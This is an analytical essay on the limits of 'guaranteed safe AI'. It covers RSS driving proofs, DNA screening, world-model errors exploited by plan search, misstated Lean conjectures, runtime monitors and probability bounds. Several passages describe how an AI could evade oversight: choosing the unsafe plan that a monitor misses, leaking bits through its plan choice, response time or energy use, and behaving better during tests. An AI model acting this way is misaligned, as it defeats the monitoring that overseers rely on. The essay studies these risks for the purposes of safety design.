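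The paper is part of a joint project to test and improve RSS. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed Weast, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to work. They point out that nobody knows the front car's braking limit, which depends on replacement brakes and tyres, tyre pressure and even the strength of the driver's leg. A car's estimate of its own limit isn't much better, since its brakes may be worn, hot or wet from a puddle. Slopes also change the limit, and so do bends, because a tyre using grip to turn has less left for braking.

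Some events break the assumptions outright. A boulder could fall on the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes would. A lorry could spill its load, as one carrying slime eels has done. In the worst case described, the front car slides down an icy hill, up the other side of the valley, and then backwards into the car that was following it at a seemingly generous distance.

Koopman and colleagues computed the gap at 25 m/s for many combinations of braking ability. If the front car brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity) and the rear car at no less than 0.6 g, the gap is about 40 metres. If ice cuts the rear car's braking to 0.05 g, the gap is 695 metres. The most cautious combination gives 727 metres, at which a lane would carry about 120 cars an hour. A single braking assumption for all conditions would therefore either require impractically long gaps in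 summer or be false on winter ice.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula omits a necessary condition. Its very short proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, but the statement of the result leaves this out. If the rear car will brake at 8 m/s² or more and the front car at 3 m/s² or less, with everything else as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car would hit the front car while both were slowing unless it started at least 1.25 metres back. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula, though with sensible braking limits the problem won't arise on an ordinary road.

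The 2017 paper already partly addresses the complaint about road conditions by allowing different limits for wet roads, ice and snow, which regulators would set. Koopman and colleagues develop this idea by dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, each with narrow limits. One region might be flat, dry motorway and another an icy slope. Engineers prove the car safe within each region, and the car switches regions as conditions change. It can switch before detecting any ice, for instance when approaching a bridge on a freezing day.

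They considered putting probabilities into the formula, but thought this would lose much of the benefit of a proof. Choosing "worst" values that are only probably the worst, they write, "simply buries the problem". They also concede that their own method may look like it just moves the uncertainty around. To some extent it does, since nobody has proved that the car will always pick the right region. But the car can check for ice, and checking would not make a 700-metre gap acceptable on a dry road.

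*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the RSS limits to the road surface. Every two seconds, an AI model uses images from the front camera to label the road as dry, wet or snowy. A table converts the label into a friction value of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, which sets the limits. In simulated tests, the car in front braked hard to a standstill. On snow, a controller with fixed dry-road limits succeeded in half of its runs, while the adaptive controller succeeded in all of its runs. The fixed controller mostly failed by sliding out of its lane. It usually kept a long enough gap, so RSS's following rule alone would not have caught the problem.

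The guarantee now depends on the label. After extra training, the image model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.4% of simulated test images. At one image every two seconds, that accuracy would mean about ten wrong labels an hour, although only some would make the car drive less cautiously than it should. Ice is a bigger worry because the system has no label for it, so even a perfectly trained image model would have to label an icy road dry, wet or snowy.

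### A standard for assumptions

When proofs about driving depend on what other drivers may do, it helps if manufacturers agree on what to assume. In 2022, the engineering body IEEE published a standard for this purpose, IEEE 2846. For a set of traffic situations, it defines the minimum that a safety model must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users.

The standard makes assumptions explicit, as Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to do. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), however, it covers only assumptions about motion and leaves regulators and manufacturers to refine them. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, puts errors in what a car perceives or predicts out of scope, and adds that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system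 in all scenarios. A mislabelled icy road would fall outside the standard. In 2024 the group published a guide to choosing and validating values, and IEEE lists a 2025 amendment to the standard.

Even cars that meet the standard may not be safe together. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues note in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) that the standard neither prescribes how a car must behave nor sets a procedure for checking whether it conforms. They illustrate the problem with points on a sheet of paper, where two points are "safe" if they are at most δ apart. Two points on opposite sides of a reference point can each be within δ of it and still be 2δ from each other. In the same way, one company's cars might assume that nobody brakes harder than 7 m/s², while another company's cars brake at 9 m/s². Both could pass a test against the same reference car. Software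 updates can also change two million vehicles overnight, so an assumption about other cars could stop being true within a day.

Regulators have begun to set such numbers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a safety model from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The model gives the car 0.75 seconds to react and assumes that the other vehicle brakes at no more than 7 m/s². That limit is a judgement about reasonable driving, since most vehicles can brake harder. Koopman and colleagues put the design limit of most vehicles at about 1 g, or 9.8 m/s².

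Researchers adjust the trade-off to suit their purposes. *SafeCast* (2025) forecasts traffic with RSS limits inferred from how nearby vehicles have been moving, which makes the limits less cautious. But emergency stops are rare, so a limit learned from ordinary traffic could easily be too low. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates dangerous situations for testing. It treats the RSS distances as too conservative for this purpose and replaces them with the distance needed by cars that react instantly and brake as hard as they can. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions computed outside the car. Any network delay would presumably count towards the response time, and in the example at 30 m/s an extra tenth of a second adds about 4 metres to the gap. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous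 Vehicles* (2026) reverses the perspective of IEEE 2846 by considering what other road users may reasonably expect of the automated car.

RSS is also in commercial use. Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz has a driving policy based on it, according to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. MOIA, the Volkswagen company that offers the service, announced that pre-series production began in March 2026, with around 500 vehicles planned. Mobileye (2026) says its system accounts for more than 60% of Germany's valid permits for testing Level 4 vehicles. So Hatfield-Dodds goes too far if he means that nobody can build a useful model that allows for everything relevant. But RSS isn't quite such a model either, because it leaves out the boulder and the reckless driver and makes a weaker guarantee to compensate.

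### Viruses and the human body

Engineers at least know which quantity to bound for brakes, but the two sides in the dispute over dangerous DNA disagree about what anyone would need to model. Dickson argued that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

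Ammann's proposal to check a virus's proteins against the surface of human cells was meant to avoid such a simulation. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the verifier would only need to model pairs of proteins in a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. The reasoning has the form

$$\text{infects}(s) \Rightarrow \text{enters}(s), \quad\text{so}\quad \neg\,\text{enters}(s) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{infects}(s)$$

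where s is the virus's genetic sequence and ¬ means "not". The premise is sound biology. Viruses can copy themselves only inside cells, so one that can't enter any human cell can't infect anybody. Ammann is therefore right that a guarantee doesn't need a simulated body. Dickson is right that *predicting* an illness would need far more than anyone can compute, but a cautious verifier can do without the prediction.

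Proving that a virus can't enter a cell is harder than Ammann's summary suggests. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that lists only human proteins would miss them. Some cells swallow particles as part of their normal work. Cell surfaces also differ from one tissue to another, and viruses mutate, so the proof would have to cover a virus's likely descendants as well. The verifier also needs a method that never misses a pair of proteins that will bind, not just one that usually predicts binding correctly. Such a method would probably have to treat every doubtful pair as a match.

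Infection is also only one way for DNA to do harm. A gene can code for a toxin, like the one that the cholera bacterium releases, which makes people ill even though the bacterium stays outside their cells. A virus of wheat or cattle could cause hunger without infecting people. Dickson himself mentions that somebody could use gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into human cells, so it wouldn't have to get in unaided. The check could therefore support the claim "this virus will not infect people", but "this DNA is harmless" would need a separate argument for each of the other routes. As with RSS, the guarantee is feasible because it covers less than the public might assume.

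A rule against entering cells would raise many false alarms, because some useful medicines work by doing so. Many gene therapies use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, and some vaccines use viruses in a similar way. Ammann accepts that the rule would block some helpful therapies and suggests a way to allow some of them. Scientists would tag every sequence that might help a virus enter cells and look for an antibody that neutralises it. Synthesizers would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody can be found. Hospitals would need to be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring system would watch for the tagged sequences in the environment.

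Ammann offers this as an illustration and says it is beyond current abilities. It would allow more useful DNA, but would require assumptions about much more of the world. The claim that a virus cannot get into a cell is about molecules, while the claim that everyone could be treated in time is about factories, hospitals and governments, which are harder to bound. The synthesizer with an approved list avoids these questions by leaving the biology to a committee.

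### People as sets of possibilities

RSS already treats drivers nondeterministically, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people in general. The model doesn't represent whether the driver in front is drunk, distracted or malicious, because none of this lets the car brake harder than its tyres allow. Physical limits like this keep the list of possible actions short.

Designers can sometimes impose such a limit themselves. Suppose a hospital pump gives 1 mg of painkiller when the patient presses a button, but never more than once in six minutes. No matter when or how often the patient or a visitor presses it, the pump will deliver at most about 10 mg an hour. If that dose is safe for the patient, the hospital doesn't need to predict when or why anyone will press the button.

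The list is less helpful when people can behave in more ways. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a street lined with parked cars, any of which might hide a child about to run out. A car with the response time and brakes from the earlier example can go no faster than about 19 km/h if the child could appear 5 metres ahead, and about 10 km/h if the child could appear 2 metres ahead. A car that always assumed the worst would bring city traffic to a halt, so Koopman and colleagues would let it use evidence about whether a child is likely to appear, such as the time of day or a ball rolling into the road. That makes the car useful again, but at night it would no longer allow for every child who might be there.

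The set of possible positions also grows with time. If a driver may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², the car could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of road after one second and anywhere in a 45-metre stretch after three. Li and colleagues add that errors in calculating these sets compound, which limits this kind of checking to short periods.

The method seems to fail for language. A person who has read a message can still do anything they could do before, including something terrible. A model that allows every possible reaction is certainly true, but it includes a disaster after every message, even "the library closes at six", so the verifier would have to block them all. To let any message through, the modeller has to claim that some reactions to it won't happen. No law of physics supports such a claim, and psychological findings are mostly averages, which can't rule out a reaction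 by a particular reader.

In a reply, Ammann wrote that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to deal with directly, partly because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked for a sketch of a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or of a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it. The request was fair, because if manipulation is a reason for having the guarantee, the guarantee needs either a model of how people can be manipulated or a way to do without one.

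Another commenter, in the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, tried to do without a model by assuming that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits of information. The AI would reveal at most one bit per use, and people would use it no more than N times. The one-bit limit comes from Ammann, who suggested requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then influence people only by choosing whether to give that answer or decline.

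The commenter objected that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that a thousand bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand in a year. (English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a thousand bits is about a paragraph.) The commenter also noted that an AI could leak information through its response time or energy use. Harm depends on what the bits are used to decide as well as on how many there are. If a general asks whether missiles are on their way, even a refusal to answer could be disastrous.

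Still, the proposal is the right kind of answer, because it limits the AI, which engineers can control, and requires only one number about people. But it also restricts what the AI could be used for. A railway could ask it for the cheapest timetable that meets a list of rules, with a further rule for breaking ties, because that question has a single correct answer, but could not ask it to explain the timetable.

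## What happens when an AI searches for plans that pass the check

A world model can be right about nearly every plan an AI might choose and still be wrong about the one it does choose. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe in the model for n steps, the policy should be safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

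### From one step to a thousand

A verified policy can break its specification only if the model is wrong at some step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it was right then, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε too, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Continuing to step n gives the rule. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000,

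$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only a 37% guarantee over a thousand steps. A 99% guarantee would need an ε of about one in 100,000. These guarantees are lower limits because many errors do no harm; for example, unexpectedly heavy rain doesn't matter when the tank is nearly empty.

The derivation requires ε to hold at each step regardless of what happened earlier. Suppose instead that the model fails at exactly one of the thousand steps, with each step equally likely. The chance of an error at any given step is still 0.001, but the model is certain to fail once. If the model is either right at every step or wrong at every step, the same 0.001 chance of error per step means a 99.9% chance of no errors.

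The model's error must stay within ε for the policy the AI chooses. Suppose that the tank's valve jams if it switches more than ten times a minute, and that the model leaves this out. Human operators almost never switch it that fast, so in ten years of records the model is wrong in only one minute out of a thousand. An AI that searches the model for the policy with the steadiest water level may choose rapid switching. The model is wrong nearly all the time for that policy, so the error rate from the records doesn't apply. An error bound for every state and every action would cover any policy, but engineers usually have only an average over past data.

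### One plan in a hundred

Suppose that 1,000 plans pass the verifier and 10 of them are unsafe in reality. Those 10 pass only because of an error in the world model, which also makes them score higher than the other 990. For example, they might save money by skipping a precaution that the model wrongly represents as unnecessary. Picking a plan at random would yield an unsafe one 1% of the time, but an AI that picks the plan with the best score would get an unsafe one every time.

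| Plans the AI compares before taking the best | Chance that its choice is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The rows differ only in how much the AI searches, with the same plans, model and verifier in each. The AI doesn't need a hostile aim to produce these results.

Real model errors would make some plans look better than they are and others worse, but a search discards the plans that look worse. Random noise is less of a problem if it changes each time the AI tries a plan. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum, 2026) shows that noise in an agent's reward does not bias one standard training method if the noise averages zero, and that more trials reduce the variation it adds. A fixed error in the model never averages out, because the AI gets the same false score each time it tries the plan.

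Dalrymple and colleagues want to relieve this pressure with specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that once a plan passes, the AI gains nothing by passing by a wider margin. In the example, however, the pressure comes from the score, which might be cost or speed. The developer could choose at random among plans that score well enough, but a random choice from the top 100 would still be unsafe 10% of the time.

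*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that errors of this general kind are almost unavoidable. In the paper, a model is exploitable if some policy A beats some policy B in reality while B beats A in the model. If the world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent may give its actions any probabilities, then every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does (or either the model or reality rates them all equal). Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help.

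The theorem does not say how large the mistake is, and B may be only slightly worse than A. The paper therefore also derives a "safe horizon". Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any outcome of any action. Let h be roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. There are then no two policies that reality and the model rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than g, as long as

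$$h < \sqrt{g/\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.001, the bound on g is about 0.1 for a horizon of 10 steps and about 10 for a horizon of 100, so a horizon ten times longer allows about a hundred times as much lost reward. The bound limits harm only if the reward takes harm into account.

### Policies trained inside a learned model

Researchers who train agents inside learned simulators face this problem in practice. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a neural network to model a battle game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's towers. Kieto then trained a policy only inside that model, in imagined games of 1,400 time steps, and tested it in real games against a fixed opponent.

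In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model tracked these collapses, but real kills and deaths did, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for gaining experience safely, so avoiding fights looked like an improvement inside the model.

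On its training data, the model predicted the right number of tower falls. But on games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as happened. Its forecasts of the heroes' and towers' health were less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The valve example has the same gap between a model's average error and its error for the policy that the search produces.

Kieto repaired the model by continually retraining it on the policy's newest real games, which brought the ratio down to 1.16. A penalty also kept the policy close to whichever version had done best in reality. The final policy won 70% of its real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the opponent also won none from that side when it played itself. The project took about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions. That is practical for a game, but nobody could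 run a power grid badly thousands of times to find the errors in its model.

Choosing by real results can also mislead, because picking the highest of several noisy results favours versions that were lucky. One early version won 45% of the games that Kieto used to choose between versions but only 34% of new games.

Robotics researchers report similar problems. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies in a learned video model, which can produce plausible but physically impossible scenes and false signals of success. Training then pushes the policy towards these false successes. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two learned models systematically overestimated how often policies succeed, especially weaker policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a policy reaches after it changes.

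None of these learned models had been proven to allow everything the real environment could do. The results are therefore a warning about guarantees that rest on learned simulators, the Level 1 models on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. They are much weaker evidence about a model that experts have audited line by line.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

AI systems that search for mathematical proofs exploit errors in the specification rather than the world model. Lean rejects faulty reasoning, but if someone writes the formal statement wrongly, it may be much easier to prove than the intended one. A search can find this kind of error in the same way it finds errors in a world model.

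*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind and outside contributors, who have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended meaning of their source. One definition was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. It required *every* coefficient to be odd, but in Lean this polynomial also has coefficients for x³, x⁴ and all higher powers, which are zero and therefore even. No polynomial fitted the definition, so anyone could have "proved" that all such polynomials have any given property.

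An AI exposed a subtler slip in a draft of problem 918 from a public list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The problem is about how many colours an infinite network of points needs so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős asked whether a network of ℵ₂ points can need ℵ₂ colours even though every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs *at most* ℵ₀, where ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. The draft left out "at most", so it required each of those parts to need exactly ℵ₀ colours.

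That version has an easy answer. If any ℵ₁ points are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, there are so many more points than colours that some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of the points. No two of these are linked, so they form a part with ℵ₁ points that needs only one colour. The network in the draft therefore cannot exist. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution, and people then traced the slip to Erdős himself, who had written "at most" in one paper and left it out of another.

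Problem 124, about writing whole numbers as sums of powers, had a similar flaw. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal version to Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, which solved it within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this before. Alexeev believed the formal version matched the published problem, so the weakness was in the source. In a forum discussion that day, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked whether the result was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

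Aristotle also found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting an error in its formal version, according to the mathematician John Baez. Problem 728 was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says that Aristotle's proof settled one version, but that at first it wasn't clear whether Erdős had meant that version.

A small calculation shows why such results were common. An audit of 100 statements in the DeepMind collection found 14 unfaithful ones, three of them weaker than intended. Suppose the same share of open problems, 30 in 1,000, have an error that makes them easy. A prover that solves all 30, but only 1% of the rest, produces about 40 results, and three quarters of them are about the wrong statement. If it solves 20% of the rest, that share drops to 13%. *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect the provers' results mostly find misstatements, as in the 1% case.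 But the project has since reclassified as solved 17 of the 100 open problems it set aside as a fixed test, so the share of spurious results is probably falling.

Better AI does not help in the same way with plans if the AI picks the plan with the highest score, because the ten unsafe plans would still score highest however many good ones it found. Mathematicians are also suspicious when a famous problem turns out to be easy, but engineers may have no idea how hard it should be to find a good plan for a power grid.

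Automated checks catch some misstatements. *AIProver* (2026) tests whether a statement's conditions can be met, and whether someone has narrowed it so much that Lean's simplest automatic methods can prove it. DeepMind's project also guards against provers that redefine terms so that Lean accepts a proof of something else. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". Checking such solutions in Lean would remove those with faulty reasoning, but not those that answer the wrong question.

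### Leaving the search nothing to find

If an over-approximation is sound, it eliminates the selection effect, because none of the 1,000 plans that pass is unsafe, however hard the AI searches. The original tank proof over-approximates the valve's behavior in this way, so it still holds if the valve jams open.

That proof can still be wrong about the rain, but the AI can't make it rain. Errors about things the AI can influence are more dangerous than equally rare errors about things it can't, since only the former attract a search. (An AI with a weather forecast could still time its plans to coincide with a storm.)

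A model that is almost sound gives much less protection than a sound one. If it leaves out one possibility in a million, a random plan will rarely run into that possibility, but a search may find a plan that does. The cautious Bayesian harm bound likewise protects against a search only if the true theory is among those considered.

Shorter horizons reduce n. With ε = 0.001, a guarantee for 10 steps holds with probability about 99%. Over a hundred such periods in a row, the probability falls back to 37% unless something corrects errors between them. If the operators measure the real state each time they renew the AI's approval, small errors can't build up from one period to the next. Renewal does not help with harm that is complete within one period, and it can miss harm that takes longer to appear than the horizon of any single check, such as water slowly weakening the tank's foundations.

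Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes uniqueness proofs to stop an AI from hiding messages or dangerous effects in details the specification leaves open. An AI that can choose freely among 1,000 passing plans can send about 10 bits of information through its choice, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If only one plan passes, it can send at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

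This defends well against hidden messages but poorly against model errors. If the developer asks for the highest-scoring plan, that plan may well be unique, and in the example it is one of the ten unsafe ones. A proof of uniqueness would then certify the plan that exploits the model, even if the AI were honest.

### Monitors and backup controllers

A *runtime monitor* compares observations with the world model during operation and reacts when they don't match. The monitor needs something safe to switch to. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply turn off a self-driving car's controller on the road, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

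Ammann describes one design in more detail, the *black-box simplex architecture*. It pairs an advanced controller, which may be an AI that nobody understands, with a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier checks only that, for at least the next two steps, the system stays in states from which the backup could recover. If the controller is about to take the system out of those states, the backup takes over. This way, nobody has to prove that the controller will always keep the system safe.

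Suppose the water tank's backup shuts the valve and switches on a pump that takes two minutes to start, then removes 4 litres a minute. If rain adds at most 2 litres a minute, the level can rise by 4 litres before the pump runs, so the backup can recover from any level up to 96 litres. In the minute between checks, the rain and an open valve can add 2.5 litres. The AI may therefore stay in control as long as the level is no more than 93.5 litres at each check.

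A monitor can also watch for rain heavier than the model allows. If rain starts adding 3 litres a minute when the level is 60 and the valve is open, the next reading is 63.5. A rise of 3.5 litres in a minute is impossible under the model, so the backup takes over. The level peaks at 69.5 litres and then falls. But if the same storm begins at 93.5 litres, the next reading is 97, and the tank overflows because two more minutes of rain would bring the total to 103 litres before the pump starts.

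The monitor detected the storm after one minute in both cases, but in the second case too little time was left. To survive that storm, the AI would have to hand over to the backup at 90.5 litres, and the owner could have calculated that threshold only by considering 3 litres of rain in advance. The set of states from which the backup can recover therefore also depends on a model.

A monitor is also too late when the first sign of an error is the harm itself, as with the fatal buttons or a leaked secret. It can also miss the error if it measures the wrong quantity. In Kieto's game, for example, a monitor of the imagined rewards would not have raised an alarm while the policy collapsed.

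Searching makes this last problem worse. Suppose a monitor would stop nine of the ten unsafe plans in time. If the AI picked at random from the 1,000 plans, the monitor would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.1%. But if interruptions lower the AI's score, and it has learned from earlier runs which plans the monitor interrupts, it will choose the unsafe plan that the monitor misses. Developers can make this less likely by not training the AI on the monitor's alarms, though a capable AI might still work out what the monitor can detect.

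Despite these limits, a monitor can add a lot to a conditional guarantee, contrary to Hatfield-Dodds's objection that it would be pointless. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of failing dangerously during a period of use, and the monitor catches 90% of those failures in time. The remaining risk is 0.1%. That figure also depends on the proof, because without it the system could fail in ways that agree with the model, which a monitor that checks for disagreements would miss. Mitsch and Platzer designed ModelPlex for this combination, deriving monitors from the same models used in their proofs.

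The objection does hold against anyone who assumes ε is zero, and the word "guarantee" encourages that assumption. In the discussion under Ammann's reply, a commenter who works on the approach said that it is one imperfect layer of protection among several, and that this would make "guaranteed safe" a misnomer.

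## What a probability bound means when the model may be wrong

Estimating the risk from a verified system requires estimating the chance that its world model is wrong. The proof can't provide that second estimate because it assumes the model is correct. When the proved risk is very small, the chance of model error can affect the overall risk estimate far more than the bound does.

### Adding the chance of a flawed argument

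Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine the two with a standard formula from probability theory. Let q be the chance that the argument for safety is unsound, r the probability of disaster if it is sound, and d the probability of disaster if it is not. Then

$$P(\text{disaster}) = r\,(1-q) + d\,q$$

A safety analysis gives only r. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and disaster would then have a probability of 1%. The total is

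$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-5}$$

or about one in 100,000, which is some 10,000 times the stated bound. Tightening the bound to one in a trillion would change almost nothing, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own argument. In their example, the formula raises a risk of one in a billion to one in a million, and someone who thinks their argument is 90% likely to be wrong should still arrive at about one in ten million.

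The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues start from the retraction rate for biomedical papers, which one analysis estimated would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, notes that CERN could call this a poor comparison, since its safety argument had received more scrutiny than most papers. On the other hand, many flawed papers are never retracted.

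Ord and colleagues separate errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. Proof-checking software nearly eliminates calculation errors but does nothing about the other two kinds. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A computer-checked calculation from the same model would have given the same wrong prediction.

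One safety analysis of the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of its producing matter that could destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The accelerator had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed an actual flaw. The argument counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The flaw turned out to be harmless, since their repaired argument gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

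Unlike an accelerator, an AI that searches a world model for high-scoring plans may find flaws in its own safety case. The 1% in the first example could then be much too low. If a flaw made disaster certain, the total probability of disaster would be one in 1,000.

### A cautious rule for doubt

Safety engineers sometimes assume exactly that worst case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who believes that a system fails on no more than a fraction p of the occasions when people need it, but has doubt x about this claim. The expert won't say anything more. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the system fails at exactly the rate p if the claim is true and every time if it is false. So

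$$P(\text{failure}) \leq (1-x)\,p + x$$

The result can never be lower than the doubt itself. Suppose someone has proved a bound of one in 10,000 and wants to claim only one in 1,000. The doubt must satisfy

$$x \leq \frac{0.001 - 0.0001}{1 - 0.0001} \approx 0.0009$$

so the expert needs at least 99.91% confidence in the proved bound. To claim one in a billion, the expert's doubt would have to be below one in a billion, which nobody could plausibly say about a model of a power grid.

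In the early 1990s, the emergency shutdown software for the British reactor Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. According to Bishop and colleagues, people at one stage seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of one in 10,000 and could therefore treat one in 1,000 as certain. By the rule, they would have needed 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000 to justify using one in 1,000, and nobody had stated a figure. Tests after the reactor got its licence supported one in 1,000 with high confidence.

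Successful operation reduces the bound quickly, because a system that always fails would fail on its first demand. The table shows the worst-case probability of failure for an expert who begins 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%.

| Demands without failure | No stated belief that the system is faultless | 90% belief that it is faultless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| 50 | 0.057% | 0.012% |
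| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.003% |

Without a belief that the system has no faults, the bound never drops below 0.05%, because in the worst case the system fails at exactly that rate. Bishop and colleagues suggest that formal verification could help justify such a belief. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) also interprets the certification of airliner software as grounds for believing that the software has no faults. It suggests asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they expect to ever fail because of a given kind of flaw.

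A proof can justify more confidence than its stated probability bound does alone, if people also have a record of safe operation. But a guarantee about outcomes requires a faultless world model as well as faultless code, which is much harder to believe in than faultless code alone. Somebody also has to notice every failure, and the record has to come from conditions like those of real use. An AI that behaves better during tests would violate this last requirement.

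Doubt about a model also doesn't accumulate in the way that independent errors do. With p at one in 10,000 and x at 0.09%, the bound for a single use is one in 1,000. Treating 1,000 uses as independent would give a 37% chance of no failures, as in the (1 − ε)ⁿ rule. But the doubt is about one fixed fact, whether the claim is true. The worst case is therefore

$$0.9991 \times 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

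Bishop and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the single-use figure for this reason.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), which extends the method, argues that the result can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. The rule can look too pessimistic to be useful, but an assessor who knows more can specify more beliefs and get a tighter bound.

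### Why testing can't establish one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why it is hopeless to measure the rate of very rare failures directly, which would otherwise help when doubt about the model far exceeds a proved bound. Regulators have wanted some aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. At exactly that rate, a single copy would run for about 114,000 years on average before its first failure. Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, at one failure per billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, even 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

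Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs one by one. If the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Engineers might instead have three teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be anything up to about one in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, perhaps because people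 make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Proving independence for a highly reliable system would take as long as testing the system itself. The same worry applies when one AI checks another, especially if both learned from similar data.

Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the expected test time in Butler and Finelli's example falls to about 16 months. Testers could run an AI through years of simulated situations in a day, but the simulator is a world model, so the results would again depend on whether the model is right.

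A popular AI system could also accumulate operating hours much faster than an aircraft. A million copies running continuously would reach a billion hours in six weeks. But those hours would come from real use, so the first failure would harm real people. The developers would also have to restart the count after any update that changed the system's behaviour.

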